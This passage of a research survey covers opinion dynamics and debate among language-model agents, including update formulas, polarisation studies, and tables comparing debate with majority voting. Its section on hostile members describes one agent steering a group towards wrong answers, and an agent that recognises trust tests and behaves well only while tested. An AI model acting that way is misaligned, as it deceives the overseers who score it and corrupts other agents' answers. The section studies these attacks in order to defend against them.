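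Dhayalkar adds that such agents break up the group's agreement. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17%. Part of this drop may be due to the definition of consensus, which requires a standard deviation below 0.12. If nine tenths of the agents agree exactly on 0.5 and the rest stay at 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.135, so the run does not count as consensus.

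### Camps among language-model agents

Several simulation studies report that language-model agents polarise. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) describes agents that moved to extreme positions when they talked in echo chambers. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of agents discussing political issues in a social network and found polarisation similar to that among people. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites this result as evidence that networked interaction can produce camps.

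Yang found that two communities of agents with opposed numerical opinions moved closer by default, with the gap between them shrinking to 38–55% of its initial size for all five models. The gap failed to shrink only when Yang instructed the agents to favour information that confirmed their views, and even then it widened by no more than 9%. Yang concludes that polarisation among these agents always has to be induced.

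Some of the conflict arises because "polarisation" can mean either a state or a process, a distinction made by Bramson and colleagues. Yang's agents did not drive each other apart, so they did not polarise in the process sense. But in the written discussions, groups based on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen stayed split without any special instruction, and a researcher who looked only at their final opinions could reasonably call them polarised.

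Yang decided who heard whom, whereas agents on a social platform can seek out similar agents. Hashemi and Macy, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed a year of posts by 32,000 language-model agents on Chirper.ai, a social platform for such agents, and found that similar agents tended to be connected. Probine and colleagues' agents, which saw randomly selected posts from fixed contacts, gave hardly any extra weight to similar opinions. The two findings are compatible because an agent can prefer similar contacts and still treat all its contacts' opinions alike. As the models of reinforcement and argument exchange showed, a preference for similar contacts can be enough to produce camps without repulsion.

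A useful check on a large simulation is to run the same agents, with the same personas and prompts, without letting them see each other's messages. If opinion camps still form, they come from the personas and the model, and the update rule contributes little. Chuang and colleagues included such a comparison in 2023.

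## Building an explicit update rule into language-model agents

Language-model agents are awkward stand-ins for people because their opinions drift towards the model's bias. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated social media discussions often end in agreement, although real platforms are known for conflict. Researchers can prompt an agent to be stubborn, but they cannot set how stubborn it is or tell from the transcript whether it complied.

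One remedy is to store each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model and let only a formula change it. The model still reads and writes the messages.

### The Bayesian belief layer

Hafsa Akbar and colleagues built agents with an explicit update rule in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, published in September 2026. Twenty agents discuss whether the town of Aldenvale should expand its railway or keep its roads. The town is fictional, so no model has a strong opinion about it.

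For each agent, the program stores two counts, f for rail and g for roads, and the agent's opinion is f/(f+g). The starting counts, f₀ and g₀, add up to the agent's prior strength. An agent that starts at 0.2 has counts of 0.8 and 3.2 if its prior strength is 4, and 3.2 and 12.8 if it is 16.

When an agent speaks, the program turns its opinion into one of nine phrases. Any opinion between 0.45 and 0.55, for example, becomes "genuinely torn and balanced". The language model sees the phrase but not the number, and writes a comment of one or two sentences. In a separate call, the model reads the comment and estimates how strongly it supports rail, as a number e between 0 and 1. The formula then updates every listener:

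f → f₀ + 0.7(f - f₀) + e

g → g₀ + 0.7(g - g₀) + (1 - e)

Each message adds one unit of evidence, divided between the two sides, and reduces the weight of everything the agent heard earlier by 30%. The starting counts always keep their full weight. The new opinion determines the phrase in the agent's next prompt, so a small change in opinion may not change the wording.

The table shows an agent that starts at 0.2 and hears only messages with e = 0.8.

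| Prior strength | After one message | After two | In the long run | Equivalent stubbornness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The last column gives the stubbornness of a Friedkin-Johnsen agent that would reach the same final opinion. For a prior strength P, it is 0.3P/(0.3P + 1).

Lasting disagreement depends on the fading of older messages, which Bayes's rule does not require. Without fading, every message would count equally, and the starting counts would matter less and less. After the 380 messages an agent hears in a run, even a prior strength of 16 would account for only 4% of its opinion. When Akbar and colleagues removed the fading, previously lasting camps merged.

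### What the language changes

To check whether an agent's prior strength shows in its behaviour, Akbar and colleagues estimated it from how far listeners' opinions moved. They used the speaker's stored opinion in this calculation, so any error had to come from how the comments were written or read.

| Prior strength set | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with GPT-5.4 mini | 0.3 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 25.3 |
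| Recovered with GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 12.6 | 26.2 |
| Recovered with Llama 4 Scout | 0.4 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 30.0 |
| Recovered with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 28.7 |

The order is always right, but the values are too low because the language exaggerates the distance between speaker and listener, which makes the listener move further than it should. Since the formula determines how far the listeners move, a good result shows that the comments convey opinions fairly accurately, but it doesn't show that a language model can behave stubbornly.

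Small distortions in messages greatly shift a group's final opinion when agents are easily persuaded. With a prior strength P of 0.1 and a mean starting opinion of 0.50, every group reached consensus, at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude and 0.01 with Llama. If every message arrives lower than the speaker meant by δ, the formula implies that the group's final opinion will be too low by δ/(0.3P). A δ of 0.01 lowers the result by 0.33 when P is 0.1, but by only 0.002 when P is 16. Groups with stubborn camps therefore ended close to the Friedkin-Johnsen prediction with all four models.

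The layer therefore does not eliminate drift. It also has not been tested on the problem it was meant to solve, because the models had no strong view on Aldenvale's railway. On a topic such as vaccines, where a model may hold a strong view, it might tone down comments it disagrees with, and listeners would then update on the toned-down version.

### Other places for the rule

A formula can also determine which agents another agent hears from. In *MTOS* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 50 agents based on Qwen 2.5 7B hold opinions from -2 to 2 on several topics. An agent can hear from a network neighbour only if their average opinions across all topics differ by at most 0.1. This rule is a version of the Hegselmann-Krause cut-off. The language model then revises the agent's opinion, and a second formula moves it slightly towards neutral.

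Averaging over topics is a questionable choice. An agent at 2 on one topic and -2 on another has the same average as one at -2 and 2, so the two count as similar although they disagree completely. The language model also still revises the opinions, so its bias can affect them. The variance of opinions fell by 1.19 with the cut-off and by 1.13 when the language model chose whom to hear, so the explicit rule made little difference. Zuo and colleagues did not compare any of this with real data.

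Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, puts the formula in the opinion update instead. The framework, published in April 2026, simulates 100 agents for 15 days after a large anti-immigration march in Dublin. Every day each agent reads the news and writes a post, which the language model scores from -1 (for immigration) to 1 (against). The new attitude is

I × old attitude + (1 - I) × (0.4 × own post + 0.3 × peer pull + 0.3 × beliefs)

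where I is the agent's inertia and "beliefs" combines its views on economic, cultural, security and humanitarian questions. The peer pull is a fraction of the distance to the neighbours' average post.

Reji cites bounded confidence as the basis for this update, but the formula has no confidence bound, so agents respond to all their neighbours however far apart their opinions are. The formula also causes an unintended drift towards neutral. Suppose an agent's attitude, post and beliefs are all at 0.8, and so are its neighbours' posts. The attitude should stay at 0.8, but the peer pull is zero, so 0.3 of the weight goes to neutral. With an inertia of 0.75, the attitude falls to 0.74 the next day. If the beliefs stay fixed and posts keep matching attitudes, it falls to 0.43 after 15 days. The agent's own post also has a weight of 0.1, against about 0.03 for its neighbours with typical settings,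 which lets the model's bias influence attitudes again. Reji reports no comparison with what people in Ireland came to think.

In the oldest of these designs, a formula controls most of the population. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) simulated 1,000 Twitter users with a system called HiSim. GPT-3.5 played the 300 most influential or active users, and a formula ran the other 700, who could not influence the first group. The main attraction was that adding formula-run users cost almost nothing. *SocioVerse2* (2026) continues the design with five classical rules for ordinary users.

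### Checks against real opinions

Mou and colleagues tested their system on real events by tuning each formula on one event or phase of a social movement and then simulating a later one for 14 steps. The table gives the correlation between the simulated and actual average attitude over time, first with the formula controlling every user and then with GPT-3.5 controlling the 300 core users.

| Rule for ordinary users | MeToo | Overturning of Roe v. Wade | Black Lives Matter |
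|---|---|---|---|
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | 0.48 → 0.70 | -0.78 → 0.36 | -0.44 → 0.12 |
| Hegselmann-Krause | 0.03 → 0.65 | -0.75 → -0.08 | -0.30 → -0.24 |
| Deffuant's model with extremists | -0.07 → 0.72 | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.61 |
| Jager-Amblard | 0.20 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Lorenz and colleagues (2021) | -0.47 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.51 |

The correlation rose in all 15 comparisons, but the error in the average attitude's distance from neutral grew in eight of them. The core users, unlike the formulas, received descriptions of real events, which may explain the higher correlations. GPT-3.5 also helped to score the real tweets, so the benchmark was not independent of the simulation.

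The results for individual users are weaker than they look. For MeToo, the agents took the right stance 97% of the time, but their average F1 score over the three possible stances was only 0.34. This average counts rare stances as heavily as common ones, and a program that gave every user the same stance could score up to 0.33.

In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) tested a formula for updating opinions against data from individual people. Their system extracts arguments for and against a proposal from messages, rates the strength of each, and adds up the ratings on each side, counting near-duplicates only once. One setting controls the weight of new arguments, and another controls the weight of the initial opinion. The researchers gave the system the messages that 2,495 participants in online discussions had received and compared the final opinions it calculated with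 the participants' own.

The typical error in predicting final opinions, on a scale from -1 to 1, was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind. More than half of all participants had not moved. For the 542 people who had moved in the direction of the arguments, the error was 0.395, compared with 0.718 under the same assumption. But Yang and colleagues could identify these people only by looking at their final opinions, so the larger improvement does not show how well the method would predict opinions in advance.

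### Reproducing an echo chamber

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (May 2026), Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 simulation by Chenxi Wang and colleagues from interchangeable parts. In the original, language-model agents see the opinions of similar neighbours and revise their own. The table shows how much each measure changed during a run, with the original simulation's figure first.

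| Network | Variance | Correlation with neighbours | Disagreement with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few agents have very many ties) | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.67, 0.58 | -0.47, -0.36 |
| Small-world | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.40, 0.30 | -0.19, 0.02 |
| Random | 0.94, 0.46 | 0.49, 0.35 | 0.16, 0.05 |

The result on the scale-free network was similar to the original. On the small-world network, disagreement between neighbours no longer fell, and on the random network, variance rose half as much as before. The original code no longer produced the published figures either.

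Sarangi and colleagues then changed one part at a time on the scale-free network. The variance of opinions rose from 2.13 to 2.72 when agents saw opinions similar to their own. It rose to 2.43 when agents saw the opinions of randomly chosen neighbours, so selecting similar opinions caused only about half of the increase to 2.72. Variance fell to 1.80 when agents saw opposing opinions, although neighbours ended up no less similar to each other.

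The echo chamber survived a move to a Twitter-like setting where agents could post, reply and like. Further changes there weakened it:

| Agents | Final variance | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.13 | -0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini, original memory | 2.99 | 0.41 |
| without a reminder of their last opinion | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| with a simpler memory | 2.64 | 0.19 |
| with neither | 2.39 | 0.12 |
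| Qwen 3.5 4B, original memory | 2.61 | -0.11 |

With Qwen, opinions spread out but neighbours hardly became more alike, so there was no echo chamber in the usual sense. Zuo and colleagues had also run Wang's simulation as a comparison, using the older Qwen 2.5 7B, and the variance fell by 1.57. Other settings may have differed, but a result that changes direction between implementations is weak evidence about people.

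### Getting out what was put in

The main objection to explicit rules is circularity. A designer who gives agents the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and places stubborn camps at both ends of the opinion scale will get lasting disagreement, and the close match with theory shows only that the program implements the rule correctly. Yang and colleagues concede that their agents' opinion changes "largely reflect that rule by design".

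A rule about who meets whom can have the same effect. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, mixed formula-run and language-model agents in networks of 50, with starting opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. In every round, each agent linked to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own initial one. As expected under this rule, clusters formed in every mixture and from every starting network. The language-model agents also abandoned their initial positions, which did not follow from the rule, leaving a variance of 0.30 compared with 0.60 for the formula-run agents.

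The objection still applies without the formula, because the prompts and the model then contain the assumptions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) traces polarisation in simulations to the way researchers write the personas. Open-ended prompts that presuppose no outcome, such as those in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, keep some assumptions out of the instructions but do not remove the model's bias.

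An explicit rule at least lets others find the assumption and change it. Anyone can find the drift in Reji's formula with a calculator, whereas finding a similar drift in a prompt takes thousands of runs. How much this helps depends on the tests that follow, and so far there is little evidence that any of these formulas describes people.

Such a simulation can support conditional claims, for example that if people update in a certain way, one news feed will divide them more than another. A claim like this is worth testing on people if it holds under several rules and several language models. Researchers should also run the formula without a language model, because only the difference between the two runs shows what the language contributed. Llama's decline to 0.01 is one such contribution, since nobody had built it into the simulation. In the ten classic models that *SocioVerse2* re-creates,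 replacing the formula with a language model left the outcomes practically unchanged, so the formula alone would be enough to answer questions about final outcomes in those models.

The choice of update rule limits which questions a simulation can be used to study. When Akbar and colleagues raised the share of agents who never change their minds from 5% to 40%, the majority's opinion rose smoothly, with no tipping point. Their formula cannot produce one, because a listener's response is always proportional to what it hears. A researcher who wants to know whether a determined minority can suddenly tip a population needs a rule with a threshold.

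## Designing debates and committees of language models

A simulated public should disagree where the real one does, but when a group of language models answers questions or judges work, agreement is useful only if it makes the answer more likely to be right. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own for a few rounds and finish with a majority vote. In a committee, the members answer separately and vote without revising their answers. Members may all agree because each found the right answer, but also because they share an error or have copied one another.

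### Voting without a debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether discussion improves on voting alone. Groups of five agents took seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and judging which of two chatbot replies was better. In the open debates, every agent read all the others' answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
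| One agent | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Vote without debate | 0.769 | 0.724 |
| Open debate, two rounds | 0.738 | 0.693 |
| Open debate, five rounds | 0.705 | 0.676 |

For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and the two-round debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 0.99 and debate 0.76. On the other six tests, voting averaged 0.732 and debate 0.734. For Llama, voting was about 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic. Debate therefore gained little or nothing on average, although it required several times as many answers.

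With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within about 1.5 points of each other on all four tests. When Qwen agents had different personas, debate scored higher than voting on medical questions (0.842 against 0.824) but lower on school mathematics (0.803 against 0.937).

Earlier reports that debate beats voting may partly reflect how researchers extracted answers from the agents' output. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's extraction method, which marked many correct answers as wrong, debate scored 0.753 on school mathematics and voting 0.670. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 0.887 and voting 0.940.

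### Why debate may not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, much like the counts for rail and roads in the Bayesian belief layer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

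Suppose all N agents have the same total count A and the same belief p in the right answer, which is its share of the count. On average, Np of them give the right answer, so the expected belief after the round is

(Ap + Np) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can still raise or lower the agents' belief in the right answer. If five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, that belief starts at 0.6. It rises to 0.8 if all five answer correctly and falls to 0.4 if only one does. Over many debates, these changes average out to zero.

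A majority vote is more accurate than a single agent. If each of five agents is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 0.683. If the agents first spend one round reading one another's answers and then vote on new ones, the probability falls to 0.667. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they now tend to be right or wrong together because they have all read the same answers.

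This advantage disappears when the wrong answer is more popular. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, an immediate vote is right with probability 0.317 and a vote after one round is right with probability 0.333. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model gives most often, so a larger committee is more likely to be wrong on questions the model usually gets wrong.

The proof applies only if the agents are identical and all hear each other, or if they are divided into isolated individuals or isolated groups of identical agents. In other networks, an agent's expected belief moves towards the average of the beliefs it hears. In expectation, the model is therefore French-DeGroot averaging with peer weights that shrink as the counts grow.

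More importantly, the model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. People who favour debate expect right answers to be more persuasive, because a sound argument should be easier to defend. The theorem therefore shows that debate needs something to make right answers more influential than wrong ones, not that debate cannot work.

The measurements fit the theorem only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat during debates. Qwen's accuracy did stay at 0.80 in medicine, but in formal logic it fell from 0.49 after the first round to 0.40 after the fifth. The largest change apparently came before the first of these measurements. Single agents solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, while agents that had debated for one round solved 54%. A martingale cannot explain a drop of that size, so the debate itself seems to have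 made the agents less accurate at arithmetic.

### Making right answers count for more

Debate would clearly beat voting if agents never gave up a right answer once they had found it. Choi and colleagues simulated this by using the answer key to lock right answers in place, and Qwen's average rose to 0.829 after five rounds. Part of this gain comes from extra attempts, since an agent that was wrong at first had several more chances to be right. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they also tried using the majority's answer in its place. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's, and in the other they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With two rounds, both versions scored about 0.763, better than ordinary debate but slightly below a plain vote.

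In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed what agents start with and how much weight they give one another. They report that their methods consistently beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six reasoning tests.

Their first change is to collect more answers than the debate needs and select as many different ones as possible to start it. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. If two of ten answers are right and five are chosen at random, there is a 22% chance that both right ones are left out.

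But selecting answers for variety also discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of ten answers are right and the other four are all different. The most varied selection of five contains each answer once, which cuts the right answer's share from 60% to 20%. To prove that variety helps, Zhu and colleagues assume that more distinct answers never make the debate less likely to succeed. In this example, that assumption holds only if the agents can tell which of the five answers is best.

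The second change is to have agents state their certainty from 0 to 10 and take the others' certainty into account. Suppose that in the five-agent example above, three agents answer correctly and two do not. With equal weights, belief in the right answer stays at 0.60. It rises to 0.65 if right answers are weighted 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, and falls to 0.55 if the weights are reversed.

Stated certainty helps, then, only if agents are more certain when they are right. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, object that language models often give high certainty to wrong reasoning, so a filter that passes on only the most certain answers can make copying worse. Zhu and colleagues train the model to state its certainty accurately. For a stated certainty w, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to log w if the answer is right and to log(1-w) if it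 is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of -0.61 if it states 0.7, but -0.93 if it states 0.95, so it does better by stating its true accuracy. They also reward right answers after the agent has read the others, so that it learns when to defer to them. This training requires a model whose weights the designer can change and questions with known answers.

### How much independence survives

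A committee is worth more than one member only to the extent that its members err independently. If the errors of n members have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n-1)r)

independent members. With r = 0.2, a committee of 25 is worth about 4.3 independent members, and no committee, however large, is worth more than five.

Committee members can lack independence even before they communicate. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which agreed on the same wrong answer far more often than would happen by chance, and the more accurate models did so most. Using several models instead of one therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

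Fadel and colleagues measured how much more independence group members lose by talking than they would alone. In each group, twenty-five agents with personas discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. As a control, the same agents started from the same first messages and went through the rounds alone, rereading only what they had written. The agents ran on Llama, Mistral or Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and another model scored every message from -1 to 1.

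The groups ended with less variance than their solo controls in 98 of 108 comparisons. Groups in which every agent heard every other agent lost 86% of their variance, and those on two sparser kinds of network lost 82% and 70%. The solo agents lost 44% on average, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. Some of that loss may come from the prompts, since only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

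Each group started with 12 agents on either side and one neutral. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that was not neutral ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents finished at the same extreme. Averaging should have left them all near zero. Just over half the agents had instructions to favour information that supported their beliefs, but this did not keep the sides apart. In the solo runs, agents became more moderate.

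The topics have no right answer, so these results show a loss of independence, not wrong verdicts. Between 62% and 69% of the groups' loss had occurred by the second round, so a vote taken after even one exchange contains much less independent information than one taken before it.

Fadel and colleagues then tried three ways of prompting agents to keep their differences. In the first, agents wrote a private reply before the public one and relied on their own view. In the second, they read the arguments without names or near-duplicates and answered twice, with a different side listed first each time. They changed their opinion only if both answers moved it in the same direction. The second method also reintroduced arguments from a side that had almost disappeared, and used a devil's advocate to challenge agents who had stopped changing. In the third, agents began each reply with an observation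 from their own occupation.

| | Mean final variance | Mean round by which variance had halved | Runs classed as unanimous or one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompting | 0.113 | 2.8 | 53 |
| Private and public replies | 0.179 | 3.9 | 46 |
| Two orders of arguments | 0.226 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Observation from own occupation | 0.187 | 3.6 | 47 |

The solo agents' final variance was 0.324, so none of the methods came close to undoing the effect of discussion. They mostly delayed the loss of variance by about a round. When agents gave separate private and public replies, the delay appeared only in the public replies, and the private replies lost half their variance as early as before.

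The method with two orders clearly did best at preventing one-sided endings. It also made agents more moderate. An agent that changes its opinion only when two answers agree may simply be harder to persuade, even with good arguments. The model that scored the messages also helped decide whether an agent's opinion changed, so the measured gain is not fully independent of the method.

Removing near-duplicates also helps prevent agents from counting copied messages as independent evidence. Suppose an agent is undecided between two options and reads three messages for the same answer, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the messages are independent, the agent should now be 93% certain. If two of the sources copied the third, it should be only 70% certain. The messages look the same in both cases, and an agent that treats copies as independent will pass on its inflated certainty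 in the next round. However, merging similar texts would also discard answers from members who reached the same conclusion separately, so it is better to record what each member had read before answering.

### Whom to trust

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use the Friedkin-Johnsen model to calculate how far one hostile member can move a group. Opinions here are the probabilities that agents give to each possible answer. The hostile member never changes its opinion. Every other member settles at

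x_i = (1-ψ) x_i(0) + ψ × (weighted mean of the opinions it hears)

where ψ combines an agent's stubbornness γ with the weight α it puts on its own current opinion:

ψ = (1-γ)(1-α) / (1 - (1-γ)α)

For example, a member with γ = 0.1 and α = 0.6 has a ψ of 0.78. If everybody hears everybody and gives the hostile member a weight of w, the hostile member's share in the group's final mean opinion is

1/N + ((N-1)/N) × wψ / (1 - ψ(1-w))

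The first term, 1/N, is the share the hostile member would have without discussion, and discussion adds the rest. If the others have no stubbornness, ψ is 1 and the hostile member's share is 100%, however small w is. This is the French-DeGroot result that one agent who never changes its opinion brings everyone it can reach to that opinion.

Star networks, in which one member (the hub) talks to all the others and they talk only to the hub, have similar formulas. The table applies the formulas to a group of six with ψ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, then changes one thing at a time.

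| | Hostile member at the hub | Everybody hears everybody | Hostile member at the edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 83% | 54% | 40% |
| 20 members, who weigh all peers equally | 81% | 22% | 13% |
| More stubborn members (ψ = 0.5) | 58% | 31% | 23% |
| Less trust in the hostile member (w = 0.05) | 83% | 31% | 24% |

Each of these protections has a drawback. More members need more computing power. More stubborn members find it harder to agree, and a well-meaning member who is stubborn and wrong also gains influence. Lowering trust requires a way to identify which members to distrust. Adding members or lowering trust does little against a hostile hub, because the other members hear nobody else. This is a practical weakness, since many systems have a central agent that coordinates the rest.

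In experiments with six-member groups and six different language models, the order was the same. Abedini and colleagues used questions that every ordinary member got right when no hostile member was present, and measured how often members who started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. This happened in 65% of cases when the hostile member was the hub, 33% when every member heard all the others, and 24% when the hostile member was at the edge. Larger groups and more stubborn members usually lowered these figures, but prompting the smallest model, Ministral 3 14B, to be stubborn made little difference.

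The Friedkin-Johnsen formula, fitted to the start of each discussion, explained between 77% and 97% of the variation in the last three rounds, depending on the model. Opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so assuming no further change might predict those last three rounds nearly as well.

Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner set trust in each agent by scoring it on questions with known answers. The scores appeared beside the agents' messages, with an instruction to rely on the scores more than on the number of agents supporting an answer. In one version, the owner set the scores beforehand using ten test questions. In another, all agents started with equal scores, which the owner updated using a random fifth of the real questions. The table shows how often agents gave up a right answer.

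| Language model | No trust scores | Random updates | Test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The accompanying text reports an improvement for every model, but MiniMax did worse with random updates.

Fixed trust scores are dangerous if a hostile member can recognise the test and behave well during it. When this happened, members gave up right answers far more often than they did without trust scores, at a rate of 0.83 for GPT-5 mini and 0.95 for GPT-OSS. Adding random updates after the test reduced these rates to 0.35 and 0.15, which is still worse than having no scores. For Qwen and Ministral, the test with random updates did better than no scores, at 0.08 and 0.36. A designer who expects such behaviour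 should keep testing at unpredictable times.

The same scores could also weight a vote on the members' first answers. A hostile member could then persuade nobody, and its influence could not exceed the weight of its own vote. This is an inference from the formula, but it makes a weighted vote the natural baseline for any trust system to outperform. The W-MSR filter for sensor networks needs no test questions, but it works on numerical values and assumes a limit on the number of faulty members.

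### Randomness and the number of voices

A group can reach a bad consensus without any hostile member if its members share a slight bias and tend to follow one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model that physicists first used for magnets. Agents choose between two options, and m is the average choice, from -1 if all choose one option to 1 if all choose the other. In a large group, it develops as

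m(t+1) = tanh((c z m(t) + h) / T)

Here z is the number of peers each agent hears, c is how strongly each peer influences the agent, and h is the model bias. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is.

When a shared leaning is near zero, each round multiplies it by about cz/T. If this factor is more than 1, the leaning grows, as a robot's preference does once its attention passes the critical value. The table shows how many agents end up choosing the favoured option when cz = 1 and the bias h is only 0.05.

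| | Each agent alone | Agents who hear one another |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 55% | 98% |
| T = 1.5 | 52% | 55% |

In groups of realistic size, the change is gradual instead of sudden. Okawa found the expected pattern in simple choices, such as between the letters O and I, and in two more practical tasks. When ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments at a low temperature, they agreed within a round or two on portfolios heavy in American shares. Groups of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judges came to favour answers written by their own model. Both groups also performed worse at low temperatures.

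The model does not fit all the results. In a task about gender stereotypes, the fitted pull between agents was negative for the GPT models, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano reached biased agreement. The paper is also inconsistent about whether seeing others' stated certainty makes agents follow one another more or less.

Okawa's formula suggests that raising the temperature, giving each agent fewer peers or mixing models could prevent biased agreement. Mixed groups of three, drawn from GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek, reached a weaker biased consensus than groups of a single model. In the practical tasks, giving agents slightly different temperatures reduced bias and improved results. However, more randomness is unlikely to suit every task, because a less predictable agent may make more mistakes on a calculation with one right answer.

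The advice to have each agent hear fewer peers seems to conflict with Abedini and colleagues' finding that larger groups are safer, but the two assume different effects from adding a peer. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the weights on peers add up to a fixed total, so each new peer reduces the influence of the others. In Okawa's model, each new peer adds to the total influence on the agent. Some of the language models that Yang tested fit neither pattern, responding to one peer but hardly at all to five.

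The spin model may also explain the one-sided endings that Fadel and colleagues observed. If their agents were above the critical value, a small chance majority would have been enough to move the group to one end. Their experiment did not test this, and a shared model bias could have had the same effect.

### Learning who should consult whom

Wu and colleagues train a small program to choose the network during the debate instead of fixing it in advance. After each round, the program receives a measure of how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and uses it to choose whether one agent in the pair should read the other's answer in the next round. A second program sets each agent's temperature and a related sampling setting. Both programs learn from whether the group's final answer is right, while the language models stay unchanged.

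With Qwen 3 8B, this did better than both open debate and voting. Tokens are the small units of text a model reads and writes. Token counts are in thousands per question.

| | Accuracy in mathematics | Tokens | Accuracy in other questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4.5 | 68.2% | 3.0 |
| 16 attempts by one agent | 66.6% | 23.7 | 66.9% | 11.9 |
| Open debate | 65.3% | 33.5 | 65.5% | 24.3 |
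| Debate with learned choice of peers | 72.3% | 10.9 | 73.7% | 7.6 |

The programs were trained on school mathematics, where there was little room for improvement (94.0% accuracy against 93.0% for voting). Most of the improvement in mathematics came from harder problem sets that they had not seen, such as problems with very large numbers, where accuracy rose from 60.5% to 73.5%. Performance fell most when Wu and colleagues removed the choice of peers, whether they then let all the programs read one another or cut all contact.

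This is consistent with the martingale theorem, which assumes that every answer counts equally. Training on questions with known answers gives the programs information that the agents in the theorem lack, just as test questions do for trust scores. It is less clear what the programs learned. Similarity alone cannot show which of two conflicting answers is right, so the programs must be using patterns of agreement that tend to go with right or wrong answers on these tests. Such patterns could change with a different model or kind of question.

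With stronger models, the method also did better than open debate, raising average accuracy in mathematics from 49.3% to 62.6% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The comparison for these models leaves out a simple vote, so it does not show whether debating improved on voting alone.

### Would a confidence bound help?

A designer could also make agents ignore any opinion too far from their own. None of the experiments above tests this, so what follows is inference from the models of opinion dynamics.

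Suppose five reviewers estimate the probability that a proof contains a mistake. Four say 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and the fifth says 0.90. With plain averaging, all five end at 0.40. With a confidence bound of 0.3, the four agree on 0.275 and the fifth stays at 0.90. The bound helps if the fifth reviewer is hostile or faulty, but if it is the only one to have found the mistake, the bound prevents the others from learning of it.

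Averaging hardly helps the lone reviewer either, because a group at 0.40 would still accept the proof. The others need to see the mistake and check it. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, locking in right answers improved results, which suggests that debates lose correct answers that an agent had found. A filter that isolates outliers would not fix this, and W-MSR has the same drawback because it drops the most extreme values.

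The confidence bound is also a poor defence against a careful opponent. A hostile member can stay within the bound and still shift the group's opinion step by step, like the faulty sensor that always reports slightly more than the others. An honest reviewer who has found a serious mistake has no reason to understate it, and so would be easier to exclude than the hostile member.

Many questions have answers with no measurable distance between them. In a multiple-choice test, for example, answer A is no closer to B than to D. With a confidence bound, each agent would then ignore any agent that gave a different answer, which would make the debate pointless.

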